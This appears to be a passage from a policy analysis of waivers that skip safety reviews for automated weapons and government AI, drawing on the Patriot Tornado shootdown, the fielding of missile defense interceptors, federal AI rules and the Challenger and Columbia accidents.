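**Identification equipment.** The Tornado's IFF had passed a check on the ground, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The board of inquiry thought a power failure was the most likely explanation, and found that the cockpit did not warn the crew of some such failures. The Patriot battery could also have queried the jet in an older, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, but it had not loaded the codes. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted mode had "performed very poorly" across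 the war.

In training, Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They practiced against generic threats and spent little time on Iraqi ones or on spotting false alarms. If the crew that fired on the Tornado had waited, the aircraft's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it.

Crews ran Patriot largely on automatic, which makes sense if dozens of missiles are arriving at once. But in 30 days Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

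The battery that shot down the Tornado lacked its own communications equipment, which was still in transit from the United States. It communicated with its headquarters through a radio relay with a neighboring battery and had poor information about the aircraft around it. Planners had also set the return route to the base without accounting for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

A person decided to fire at the Tornado, and the Ministry of Defence found that the crew had followed its rules of engagement. A rule requiring a human in the loop would not have saved the aircraft, because the crew had only a minute to decide, their screen showed a missile, and they had been trained to trust the display.

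### What a review could have caught

| Cause | Known before the war? | Could a review before fielding have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria broad enough to fit a descending jet | Neither inquiry says so | Yes, by trying the software on friendly aircraft |
| Poor encrypted identification | Yes, from many training exercises | Yes, but the repair went beyond Patriot |
| Hidden fault in the Tornado's IFF | No | No, though reviewers could have asked what Patriot does when a friendly aircraft cannot answer |
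| Training to fire early and trust the system | Yes, the Army taught it | Yes |
| Largely automatic operation | Yes, it was part of the design | Yes, if reviewers had pictured a sky full of friendly aircraft |
| Missing radios and codes | The battery must have known about the radios | No, these gaps arose during the deployment |
| Return routes that ignored the Patriots | Neither inquiry says so | No, planners drew them up for this war |

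Ordinary trials could easily have missed the classification fault. Patriot crews shot down two aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or roughly one in 20,000. Suppose testers had flown friendly aircraft past a battery and waited for a mistake, with the same chance of one on each flight. A thousand flights would have given them about a 5 percent chance of seeing even one shootdown, and they would have needed about 61,000 flights for a 95 percent chance. (The real odds varied a great deal from flight to flight, and two events are a thin basis for a rate.)

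A test aimed at the weak point would have cost far less. Testers could have switched off a jet's IFF, had the pilot descend toward a battery and checked what label appeared on the screen. The senior review's item on risks to non-targets now prompts that kind of question, but a waiver removes the item.

But Patriot would probably not have gone to senior review even if the directive had existed then, because its use in Iraq fits the exemption for supervised defense of bases fairly well. The best-documented case of a highly automated US weapon killing friendly forces thus involves a type of weapon that the Pentagon later exempted from the review.

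The encrypted IFF's poor performance was already known. The Defense Science Board called it "not exactly a surprise" and said that it remained puzzled why nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it. DOT&E described a similar lapse with the Joint Standoff Weapon, a glide bomb. A Navy test report had recommended looking into an error in how the bomb estimated wind, but nobody acted, and bombs missed their targets in Iraq in early 2001. In cases like these, another set of officials reading the same test results would help only if they could hold the weapon back or attach conditions to its use, as the three officials in the senior review can.

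Timing would also have been a problem. Patriot had been in service since the 1980s, and a review of the new missile would not necessarily have re-examined how the old software selected targets. Moving a system built for heavy missile raids into airspace crowded with friendly jets seems like the kind of substantial change that now requires senior officials to review a weapon again, but someone would have had to notice the change while the Army was preparing for war.

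The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over Patriot's major actions. That required new software, displays and training, so a commander could not have ordered it just before the invasion.

### Missile defense leaves the normal rules

GMD launches interceptors from underground silos. In space, each interceptor releases a kill vehicle, a small craft that finds the incoming warhead with its own sensors and steers into it. Officers decide to launch against a particular attack, so GMD would probably count as semi-autonomous under the directive, though the kill vehicle has to tell the warhead from any decoys without human help.

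In January 2002, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld turned the office in charge of missile defense into the Missile Defense Agency. His memorandum exempted the agency from the rule that commanders must specify requirements for a new weapon, according to Government Executive's *Oversight of missile defense agency reduced* (2002). The agency also did not have to report on schedules and costs, and the Pentagon's testing office would not oversee many of its tests. Pete Aldridge, the under secretary in charge of buying weapons, said such oversight had often meant intrusive paperwork and overlapping requests for information.

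The agency was to build its defenses in two-year blocks and describe what each block could do. Normally the Pentagon compares a weapon's performance with written requirements before deciding to buy it. Under the new method, the agency could acknowledge shortcomings, field a limited version and keep working on the faults. This suits a technology whose limits nobody knows yet, but it makes failure hard to establish because there are no written requirements to measure the weapon against.

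Rumsfeld's reorganization may also have weakened the testing law. Kadish (2002) told Congress that missile defense was now one system, made of elements that roughly matched the old major programs. Section 4171 applied to major programs, so a lawyer could have argued that GMD, now only an element, no longer had to finish operational testing on its own before full production. Congress closed that gap in 2017 by naming missile defense elements in the law.

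The testers had more access than the memorandum suggested, though they could not stop the agency from fielding the system. Christie wrote that his staff had seen very little of the program before the change, but that by the end of 2002 they had all the information they needed to judge it.

### GMD's tests, before and after 2004

GMD made its first successful intercept in 1999. According to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, data from the test range guided the interceptor close to the target before the kill vehicle guided itself the rest of the way. By the end of 2002, GMD had hit its target in five of eight attempts. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a group critical of the program, counted 11 hits in 27 tests through June 2002 for all defenses of this general type, including earlier and sea-based ones.

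The tests were also easy. The agency planned one in fiscal year 2002 as an exact repeat of an earlier success. The main change in the next test was a few more balloons near the target, which were not meant to resemble an enemy's decoys. DOT&E concluded that GMD had "yet to demonstrate significant operational capability".

Christie did not blame the agency for keeping its tests simple. An outside panel had accused an earlier version of the program of a "rush to failure", and the engineers responded with small, careful steps. Simple tests are a sensible way to develop a difficult technology, but they became a problem when the government used them to justify fielding it.

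President George W. Bush announced the deployment in December 2002, the same month a kill vehicle failed to separate from its booster in a test. The plan was to place ten interceptors in Alaska and California in 2004 and ten more in Alaska the next year. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Aerospace World* quoted Kadish as saying, "Some things will work and some things won't," but reported that he was confident one missile could hit another. The agency did not attempt another intercept before it began loading the silos in 2004. In the next two attempts, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor never left the ground.

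Congress restored some of the outside checks more than a year after the first interceptors went into their silos. Section 234 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2006* (2006) required the testing office to approve a plan for testing each new block and to report on whether the block worked.

Defense Daily's *GAO Sees MDA Improvements But Still Wary Of NGI* reports that in March 2019, two interceptors launched one after the other hit a target simulating an intercontinental missile, a first for the program. Another interceptor hit its target in December 2023, bringing the record since fielding to seven hits in twelve attempts. That is slightly worse than the five in eight before fielding, but the later targets were more demanding.

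The United States could fire several interceptors at each warhead. If each interceptor had a 60 percent chance of hitting and they failed independently, the chance that four would all miss would be less than 3 percent. But interceptors of the same design can share a flaw, in which case firing more of them helps much less.

### The cost of fixing it later

The agency tried to replace the early kill vehicles with a redesigned one, but costs more than tripled before the Pentagon canceled the project in August 2019. Defense Daily's *GAO Finds MDA Had Numerous Warnings About RKV Issues, Costs Tripled* reports that auditors found that experts inside and outside the program had repeatedly warned of the technical risks, and that the agency and its contractors had not dealt with them adequately.

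The agency then began developing a new interceptor, due in 2028. Government auditors found in 2024 that it planned to overlap design and production again, this time to speed up flight tests (Defense News, *Next gen homeland defense interceptor plans are risky watchdog says*, 2024). Congress was pressing for an earlier date. GAO (2024) also reported that the agency was testing the interceptor with simulations that did not fully represent how the military would use it.

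The decision to field GMD in 2004 explains only part of these problems. The redesigned kill vehicle was a separate project with its own mistakes, and a program that waited longer to field interceptors would also have needed new ones as enemy missiles improved. But once the first interceptors were on duty, the agency had to maintain them while developing their replacements, and each delay in the new design meant relying longer on the old one.

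Buying a small first batch is a middle course between waiting and buying in quantity. In 1988 the Air Force supported a first batch of 40 C-17 cargo jets, but the Secretary of Defense cut it to 10 because operational testing had not begun, according to *Big Dreams Still Need Oversight*, a critical account of Rumsfeld's changes by the watchdog group POGO. A small batch still gives commanders something to use in an emergency, and leaves fewer copies to repair if testing finds faults.

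### Some defense or none

Rumsfeld argued that a weapon need not be perfected before it is used. If that were the standard, "we wouldn't be flying in airplanes today", he told reporters in December 2001, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *BMDO Renamed 'Missile Defense Agency'*. But hardly anyone was asking for perfection, and airliners have to pass tests before they carry passengers. His better argument was that the United States had no defense at all against a long-range missile, so even an unreliable one would be an improvement.

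Patriot's record in the war gave defenders of early fielding some evidence. The system engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was protecting, and none caused damage or loss of life among coalition forces. The Defense Science Board called this "a substantial success". The hurried PAC-3 accounted for only two of the nine, according to the Arms Control Association, and the older missile accounted for the rest. But commanders could not have known in advance that the older missile would do so well, and the Iraqi missiles were slower than the Scuds of the 1991 war and, unlike them, did not break up in flight. Sending the PAC-3 was reasonable, and keeping it at home would not have corrected the software that misclassified aircraft as missiles.

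GMD's defenders have less evidence to cite, because no enemy has fired a long-range missile at the United States. The interceptors may have deterred an enemy, but nobody can measure that. Christie accepted that building the Alaska site would address a long-standing complaint by making tests more realistic. But he called it "a test bed, first and foremost" and warned that its performance in a real attack would be very difficult to estimate.

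The argument that some defense is better than none is strongest when a failed defense leaves people no worse off than having none. An interceptor that misses a warhead over the Pacific nearly meets that condition, unless leaders took greater risks because they trusted it. But a Patriot that fires at the wrong aircraft or a loitering munition that attacks a fuel truck causes deaths that would not have happened without it, so the weapon's advocates have to show that it saves more people than it kills.

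## Waivers in federal rules on government use of AI

The Pentagon fielded Patriot and GMD under rules written for weapons of all kinds. Since 2024 the White House has also issued rules on the government's own use of AI, and these include waivers. These rules don't cover autonomous weapons, which remain under the directive. They are still useful models for the urgent-need waiver because they address how an agency can skip a safety check on AI and still keep track of what it skipped.

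### The 2024 national security framework

President Joe Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024. The White House's accompanying *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) set detailed rules for AI in national security systems, broadly those that agencies use for intelligence, military operations and classified information.

"High-impact" uses included identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military action, and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. Before such a use, an agency had to weigh the risks against the benefits, test the AI in a realistic context and train its operators. Where practicable, someone not directly involved in developing the AI had to evaluate it. Agencies had until April 2025 to start following these practices.

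An agency's chief AI officer could waive one or more of the practices for a specific AI application, after consulting civil liberties and privacy officers or other relevant officials. The chief AI officer first had to assess the risks of that system in its setting, and then find in writing that following the practice would do one of three things:

- increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety;
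- create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations;
- cause exceptionally grave damage to national security.

A waiver could last a year at most, though the officer could renew it. The officer could not delegate the decision and had to keep a central record of waivers. The agency's leadership had to be told of each waiver immediately. Within three days, the head of the department and the president's national security adviser had to receive an account of its scope, the reasons for it and the supporting evidence. The officer had to reassess a waiver if the conditions in which the agency used the AI changed significantly.

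Each year, the Secretary of Defense also had to publish the total number of the department's waivers and the number still active. It is unclear whether the Pentagon ever did so. But the requirement weakens the case for secrecy about the senior review, because the White House evidently thought that publishing the number of waivers in national security systems would not help an enemy.

The framework's prohibitions had no waiver, and the chief AI officer could waive only its risk practices. One prohibition covered using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained oversight. That prohibition applied even in an emergency, although the deputy secretary could waive the senior review of the weapon that carried out the strike.

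### The repeal and the missing replacement

On June 5, 2026, the White House rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance" in NSPM-11, which ended the framework and its waiver. The privacy advocacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum had no equivalent list of prohibited uses, high-impact uses and minimum practices.

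President Trump ordered a replacement. The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for such systems, and the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, had until September 3 to issue a policy on AI in national security systems. The policy should match the rules for other government systems as far as appropriate. If the drafters followed that instruction closely, they would include a waiver much like the one for civilian agencies.

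It is unclear whether they have issued the policy, and Trump did not require them to publish it. Two related documents, a joint strategy on AI risk and a standard set of testing methods, were due in early October, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). Trump's instructions for all three documents do not mention waivers.

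The repeal took effect immediately, so for at least some time there were no government-wide risk practices for national security AI, and agencies had no such requirements to waive. Agencies may have kept following their own policies in the meantime, since Trump told them to update those policies only after the new guidance came out.

### M-25-21 and civilian AI

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, sets the rules for most other government AI. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum in April 2025 but kept much of the earlier memorandum's approach to risk. AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to adopt seven practices for such AI, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring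 and a way for people to appeal. They had to stop using any high-impact AI that did not comply.

The waiver closely resembles the one in the 2024 framework. After a risk assessment of the particular system, the chief AI officer must personally find in writing that a requirement would increase risks to safety or rights overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. Damage to national security is not a separate ground. The waiver has no fixed end date, but the officer must certify every year that it is still valid. The officer must also keep a central record of waivers and report each one to OMB within 30 days.

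M-25-21 requires agencies to publish more about waivers than the framework does. An agency must publish a summary of each waiver with its justification, or announce that it has none. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also requires an agency to publish how many of the AI uses it keeps off its public list have a waiver, and how many requirements it waived for each. The Pentagon does not have to publish an inventory of its AI, but OMB did not excuse it from reporting waivers for systems that M-25-21 covers.

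Both waivers are weak because the official who grants them is also in charge of promoting AI in the agency. Under the 2024 framework, that official also had to identify and remove barriers to its use. Neither set of rules gives privacy officers or other officials a veto over waivers. Hicks was in a similar position, since she could waive the review of autonomous weapons while leading Replicator.

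### Exceptions for AI contractors

NSPM-11 contains a different kind of waiver. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, such as its policy that suppliers should not be able to disable AI that troops depend on. The introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's article describes the termination rule as largely a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with an AI company, evidently Anthropic.

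Agency heads may set up a process for exceptions where they need the company "to responsibly steward United States national security". Trump's examples include operational imperatives, testing arrangements and sharing intelligence on threats. Each exception must have a set length of at most one year and extra oversight. Within 30 days, the agency head must personally report it in writing to the president's advisers on national security and on science and technology.

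This exception lifts a penalty on a supplier, so it does not remove a safety check. It could preserve one if an agency used it to keep buying from a company that limits what its AI may do.

Trump did not forbid agencies from renewing an exception, so an agency might grant one after another. He also did not require agencies to publish the exceptions or tell Congress about them.

### What these designs add to the directive's clause

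| | Urgent-need waiver | 2024 framework (rescinded) | M-25-21 | NSPM-11 contract exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The deputy secretary | The chief AI officer | The chief AI officer | The agency, under a process its head sets up |
| Finding | Urgent military need; the directive does not require it in writing | Written, after a risk assessment of the system | Written, after a risk assessment of the system | The relationship is necessary for national security |
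| Duration | No limit | One year, renewable | No limit, but yearly certification | One year at most; renewal not mentioned |
| Central record | Not required | Required | Required | Not required |
| Report | To Congress, within 30 days | To the national security adviser, within three days | To OMB, within 30 days | To two presidential advisers, within 30 days |
| Publication | None | Yearly totals | A summary of each waiver, or counts for withheld uses | None |

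The written finding would probably change the decision most. The law on notifying Congress already requires the Pentagon to write down its reasons, but only after the waiver. The two AI rules require the official to give written reasons specific to the system before granting the waiver. In the loitering munition example, the deputy secretary would have to explain, based on an assessment of the munition's risks, why the senior review itself would unacceptably delay a critical operation, and not only that the commander needs the munition in 60 days.

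A year is a long time for a waiver to last when an Army unit could use the weapon every day, but the 2024 framework's reassessment rule helps. If a commander moved the munition from an empty valley to the edge of a town, someone would have to reassess the waiver before the year ended.

A central record of waivers matters mainly inside the Pentagon, where a new deputy secretary should be able to find out which weapons in service have never had a senior review. Publishing the record lets outsiders compare the official account with what they see, though for weapons the Pentagon would probably have to publish only the number of waivers.

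### One known waiver

Figures on waivers are scarce. Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, of which 445 were high-impact, according to Government Executive (2026). After the April 2026 deadline, the federal technology news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that most did not mention waivers and that the Department of Energy was one of the few using any.

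The best-documented waiver under M-25-21 was unnecessary. The department had waived the independent review of a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work, but it had also classified the tool as not high-impact, so the tool did not need the review.

Under the Biden-era rules for civilian agencies, OMB gave 206 uses of AI an extra year to comply, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* (2024). These were extensions rather than waivers, so agencies still had to adopt the practices when the year ended. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, wrote in its *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* (2025) that it had no distinct criteria for deciding on waivers. The National Archives later limited waivers to "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

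The inventories suggest that agencies had not adopted the practices, despite the lack of waivers. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside tally of OMB's data, found that agencies had left each safeguard field blank for about 71 percent of the 445 high-impact uses. They reported an established independent review for 37 uses and an established appeal process for 16. These figures make compliance look worse than it was, because OMB requires answers only for fully deployed AI. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, had 215 high-impact uses but had deployed only 90, and it told FedScoop that it had met the requirements.

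Some agencies missed the deadline. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) posted its update in July, three months late. In January, FedScoop reported that the department's immigration enforcement agency, ICE, had been using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs, before finishing the impact assessment. To keep using such a tool after April 3 without the assessment, ICE would have needed a waiver under M-25-21.

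### Easier ways around the rules

Agencies could also avoid the practices by changing a tool's classification or status. The Department of Energy reclassified two Copilot office assistants as not high-impact, which may well have been correct, since an office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. The changes at DHS are harder to defend. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travelers without giving a reason and erased the safeguards it had previously listed. ICE moved its license plate reader back to "pilot" status, which can exempt it from the practices, although it had been operating since September 2025.

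AI Analytics counted 110 uses across the government that OMB presumes to be high-impact but that agencies decided were not. Some of the pressure to read the category narrowly comes from the government's personnel office, which advised in August 2026 that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants likely falls outside it, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). In April, the Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses. By September, its inspector general was calling for better classification, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

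Reporters found the DHS changes by comparing two versions of a public list, so publication did some good. But it did not make DHS explain the changes, even though M-25-21 calls for a public justification whenever an agency decides that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) concluded in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had not met even the administration's minimal standards.

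A service can similarly avoid the senior review by classifying its weapon as semi-autonomous, and nobody outside the Pentagon can compare two versions of the Pentagon's records on such weapons. If Congress tightened only the urgent-need waiver, services would be more tempted to use that classification.

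## Whether checks are dropped when they matter most

The public record contains no urgent-need waiver, so nobody can judge the clause by counting the waivers that went wrong. The main worry about it rests on an argument instead:

1. War raises the pressure to waive the senior review.
2. War also raises the number of times troops use a weapon, and with it the harm from a fault that nobody has found.
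3. Therefore waivers tend to fall where the review is worth most.

### Testing the argument

The first premise is mostly right. A waiver requires an urgent military need, and such needs are common in war. In 2003 the Army took the PAC-3 missile to the Gulf even though the missile had done badly in tests run by soldiers.

But officials can feel the same pressure in peacetime. The Pentagon reorganized its weapons buying in late 2025, and *Defense Acquisition System Reforms* (2025), a guide for contractors by the law firm WilmerHale, called speed and meeting deadlines critical in the new system. Two months later Hegseth told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". According to Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*, Democratic lawmakers have since written to defense officials, worried that the Pentagon put adopting AI ahead of governing it and that faulty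 AI-assisted operations may have followed. These are allegations, and they aren't about waivers. Officials also don't always drop checks in wartime. The MRAP program, for example, kept its mandatory tests but changed their order.

For most weapons, checks do matter most in wartime. Faulty software in a munition harms nobody while the munition is in a warehouse. War also brings decoys and jamming, which expose faults that would not appear on a test range without them. Heavy use gives engineers more chances to notice a fault, but that helps less with a munition that strikes beyond its operators' sight.

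A review may prevent more deaths in war than at any other time and still cause more deaths through delay than it prevents. Waiving it would then be the right decision, even though the check would be dropped when it prevents the most deaths, as the argument predicts.

### When a waiver pays

Waiving the review pays if

L × T > p × q × H

L is the losses per month from not having the weapon, and T is the number of months the review adds. On the other side, p is the chance of a serious fault, q is the chance that the review would catch it, and H is the harm the fault would cause.

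T and q are easy to overstate. The Army must test the weapon with or without a waiver, so T is only the extra time the senior officials need, and q is only the chance that they catch a fault the Army's own testers and lawyers would have let through. If Horowitz is right that the military puts reliability first, q is small.

The table applies the rule to the loitering munition from the earlier example, using only invented numbers. If the munition has a serious fault, it goes wrong in one firing out of ten, kills two people each time, and stays in use for five months before anyone notices.

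| | Peace, 10 firings a month | War A, 100 firings a month | War B, 400 firings a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per month of delay (L) | 0.1 | 5 | 5 |
| Months of review (T) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Deaths from delay** | **0.3** | **15** | **15** |
| Chance of a serious fault (p) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance the review catches it (q) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Deaths if the munition is faulty (H) | 10 | 100 | 400 |
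| **Deaths the review prevents, on average** | **1** | **10** | **40** |
| Better choice | Review | Waive | Review |

In both War A and War B, delaying a weapon does 50 times as much harm as in peacetime. A fault in the weapon does 10 times as much harm as in peacetime in War A, and 40 times as much in War B. The waiver is the better choice in War A but not in War B.

Whether the waiver is worthwhile depends on how much good each firing does, not just on how often troops fire the munition, because heavier use usually does more good too. With these numbers, the munition must save at least one life for every 30 firings to justify the waiver. It saves one for every 20 in War A, but only one for every 80 in War B, where troops shoot at poorer targets. So the second premise is true but proves less than it seems to, because more engagements can multiply the losses from delay as well as the harm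 from a fault.

The rule leaves out harm that nobody can count in lives, such as a host country closing its bases to US forces after an accident. It also requires an estimate of p, which officials can only guess before they see the evidence.

### Between a full review and none

Besides waiving the review or completing it in full, officials could shorten it. Suppose the three reviewers looked at the most dangerous failures first and finished in one month, catching 40 percent of serious faults instead of 50.

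Or suppose the Army gave the munition to a few units, for daylight use in empty valleys, during the three-month full review. Troops might get 60 percent of its benefit over that time. If it had a serious fault, the restricted use might cause only 10 percent of the total harm. The next table adds up the expected deaths from delay and from faults, again with invented numbers.

| | Peace | War A | War B |
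|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | 2 | 20 | 80 |
| Full review, three months | 1.3 | 25 | 55 |
| Short review, one month | 1.3 | 17 | 53 |
| Limited fielding during a full review | 1.2 | 17 | 50 |

In War A, where the waiver did better than the full review, both middle courses, a short review and limited fielding, did better than the waiver. In War B, they did slightly better than the full review. An official who considers only whether to waive the review would miss the best option in both wars. The short review wouldn't need a waiver, since the directive sets no minimum time. Limited fielding would need a waiver that states the limits.

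Limited fielding works only if the limits exclude the conditions that make the weapon dangerous. Suppose the fault had nothing to do with light or traffic, and restricted units made deadly errors as often as unrestricted ones. The total would rise to about 20 in War A, no real improvement on a waiver, and to about 60 in War B, worse than a full review. Officials would have to choose the limits before they could learn from the review which conditions were dangerous.

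### Why officials may misjudge

In War B the full review saves lives on average, but it usually won't look that way. There is a one in ten chance that the munition has a fault and the review catches it. Nine times out of ten, 15 people die because of the delay and the review prevents no deaths. Deaths from the delay appear in this month's casualty reports, while deaths from a fault would come later and might never be traced to the munition.

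*Chaos and Rules* (Gross 2003), a law professor's study of emergency powers in democracies, gives psychological reasons to expect such mistakes. People short of time rely on mental shortcuts, such as judging an event likely if similar events come easily to mind. After one attack, this makes another seem likely. Gross was writing about terrorism, but a deputy secretary reading about rocket attacks is in a similar position. The same shortcut can also delay a useful munition, because an official who has just heard that a Patriot shot down a friendly jet might overrate the danger of faults.

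Gross's point about who is harmed is harder to answer. People accept emergency measures more readily when the whole community expects to benefit and the burdens fall on outsiders, who often cannot vote. The munition would protect US troops, while much of the risk would fall on people like the driver of the fuel truck. Suppose all the victims of a fault in War B were foreign bystanders, and an official gave each of their deaths a third of the weight of a soldier's. The 40 deaths that the review prevents would count as about 13, fewer than the 15 from delay, so the official would favor the waiver.

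Other legal scholars are less worried about decisions in emergencies. In *Accommodating Emergencies*, Posner and Vermeule (2003) criticized the view that constitutional rules should stay fully in force during a crisis. In a 2004 reply to a critic, they suggested that public support for tighter security with a moderate loss of liberty may come from "a simple recalculation of costs". They later argued in *Emergencies and Democratic Failure* that democracy is no more likely to fail in emergencies than in normal times.

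The decision rule partly supports waivers. If the losses from delay rise fiftyfold, a sensible official should reconsider the review. But the waiver clause doesn't require anyone to estimate either those losses or the benefits of the review. The losses from delay also fall when the fighting stops, so the same reasoning would favor carrying out the skipped review at that point, which the clause doesn't require.

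### How exceptions become routine

A deputy secretary could easily grant several waivers without a disaster following. If each weapon has a one-in-five chance of a serious fault, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of five weapons has one. The deputy secretary could then mistake luck for proof that the review was never needed.

NASA, the US space agency, learned the wrong lesson from a run of safe space shuttle flights. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. In July 1985, after engineers found a joint whose main seal had failed, NASA placed a constraint on later launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, then waived the constraint six times in a row, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*.

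On January 28, 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. Engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised against launching below 53°F, and the temperature was 36°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA, testified that he had told everyone about the O-ring problem. But the commission that investigated the accident found that the senior managers responsible for the launch didn't know about the launch constraint imposed because of that problem, or about the waivers that had allowed flights to proceed despite it.

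The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who began studying the Challenger disaster as a case of misconduct, told Times Higher Education that the actions she had taken for violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules". She called what had happened the normalization of deviance, meaning that departures from a safety standard gradually become ordinary. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* summarizes her account, in which pressure to produce, poor communication and workplace culture all contribute. Because the shuttle kept coming back, the engineers' repairs seemed to work, and NASA came to see the O-rings as an acceptable risk.

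This matters for the urgent-need waiver because the rules allow it too. An inspector looking for violations would find none, even if an official had granted six waivers.

In 2003 a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank of another shuttle, Columbia, during launch and struck the shuttle's wing. The damage destroyed the shuttle on its return and killed its crew of seven. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA's first decision to accept foam damage had set a precedent. After that, engineers treated each harmless strike as evidence that the shuttle could withstand more. The board wrote that "each decision seemed correct" when taken one at a time.

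After a large piece of foam hit a space shuttle booster in October 2002, NASA managers gave themselves until after the next launch to correct the problem. They then moved the deadline to after Columbia's flight. Officials could similarly postpone a weapons review that they had skipped to meet an urgent need.

*NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* cites a newspaper count that Columbia launched with 1,672 waivers for flaws in critical systems, twice as many as Challenger had. A member of the investigation board told Time that many were legitimate and that every launch would have some. The number alone doesn't prove carelessness, but a dangerous waiver is hard to spot in a list that long.

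The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also objected that NASA's shuttle program controlled its own schedule and costs as well as waivers of its technical requirements. It recommended that an independent engineering authority take over all such waivers. The deputy secretary of defense is less involved with any one weapon than a shuttle manager was with the shuttle, but now chairs the board that guides the Pentagon's drone program.

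While Columbia was in orbit, managers refused a request from engineers for pictures of the wing. The engineers then had to show that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. The board that investigated the accident wrote that NASA had "inverted this burden of proof", since operators should have to prove that a risky operation is safe. A waiver of the senior review has a similar effect, because anyone who doubts the weapon then has to show that it isn't ready, and may need test results that don't exist yet.

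The NASA case is only partly comparable. Mulloy repeatedly waived a constraint that came from a known flaw in one design, whereas a deputy secretary might waive the review of several different weapons, none of which had shown a fault. The closest match would be if officials renewed the waiver for a single munition with every software update.

Gross describes a similar drift in emergency laws. In the 1970s, a US Senate committee found that nearly 470 pieces of emergency legislation were still in force and that the country had been in a nearly continuous state of emergency since 1933. In 1988, the British government restricted suspects' right to silence in Northern Ireland. Ministers presented this as a measure against terrorists, but the text covered every criminal suspect. Six years later, Parliament extended almost identical provisions to England and Wales, and people who had not opposed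 the first restriction found it hard to resist the second.

Gross compares emergency powers to a drug a patient needs in ever larger doses, because each crisis starts from the powers the government used in the last one. If the same were true of weapons reviews, a waiver granted during a war would make a later one granted during a tense peace seem modest. The evidence concerns civil liberties, not weapons testing, but a waiver without an end date could stay in force after the emergency ends, as emergency laws have.

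### The case for having a waiver

The Pentagon could stop this drift by abolishing the waiver, which Human Rights Watch counts as a loophole, but Gross's work suggests this might go wrong. Refusing to bend the rules in an emergency keeps them clear, but critics call it naive or hypocritical because officials under enough pressure use extraordinary powers anyway. Without a waiver, a service in a hurry would have even more reason to classify its attack drone as semi-autonomous, so that neither the deputy secretary nor Congress would see it.

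Writing an exception into the rule, as the Pentagon has done, is more flexible but easier to manipulate. Gross prefers a third approach, which keeps the rule strict. In a grave emergency, officials may break it if they think they must, as long as they openly acknowledge doing so. The public, usually through the legislature, then decides whether to approve what they did or hold them to account. Gross argues that breaking the rule is riskier for officials because they can't be sure of approval.

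That approach suits the senior review poorly at present, because the Secretary can lawfully change the directive and so would have nothing to confess. It would make more sense if Congress wrote the review into law, because a Secretary who fielded an unreviewed weapon would then need Congress to forgive the breach. But it depends on candor, which is hard to check when the weapon is secret. Program managers and commanders would also have to take part in breaking the law, perhaps to save a few weeks.

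A simpler defense of the waiver is that people also die when a weapon is delayed. In War A, five more people die if officials insist on the full three-month review than if they waive it. If officials couldn't shorten the review or limit the weapon's use, allowing no exceptions would mean accepting those deaths for the sake of consistency. This is a good reason to have a waiver, but not an indefinite one, or one granted without considering whether a one-month review would be enough.

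### Review alongside development

To make waivers less tempting, Wood and Hamilton propose that the United States and its NATO allies place legal and operational advisers inside defense companies, to give advice when the companies want it. Review would then run throughout development instead of happening once at the end. The advice would support the legal review and testing as well as the senior review.

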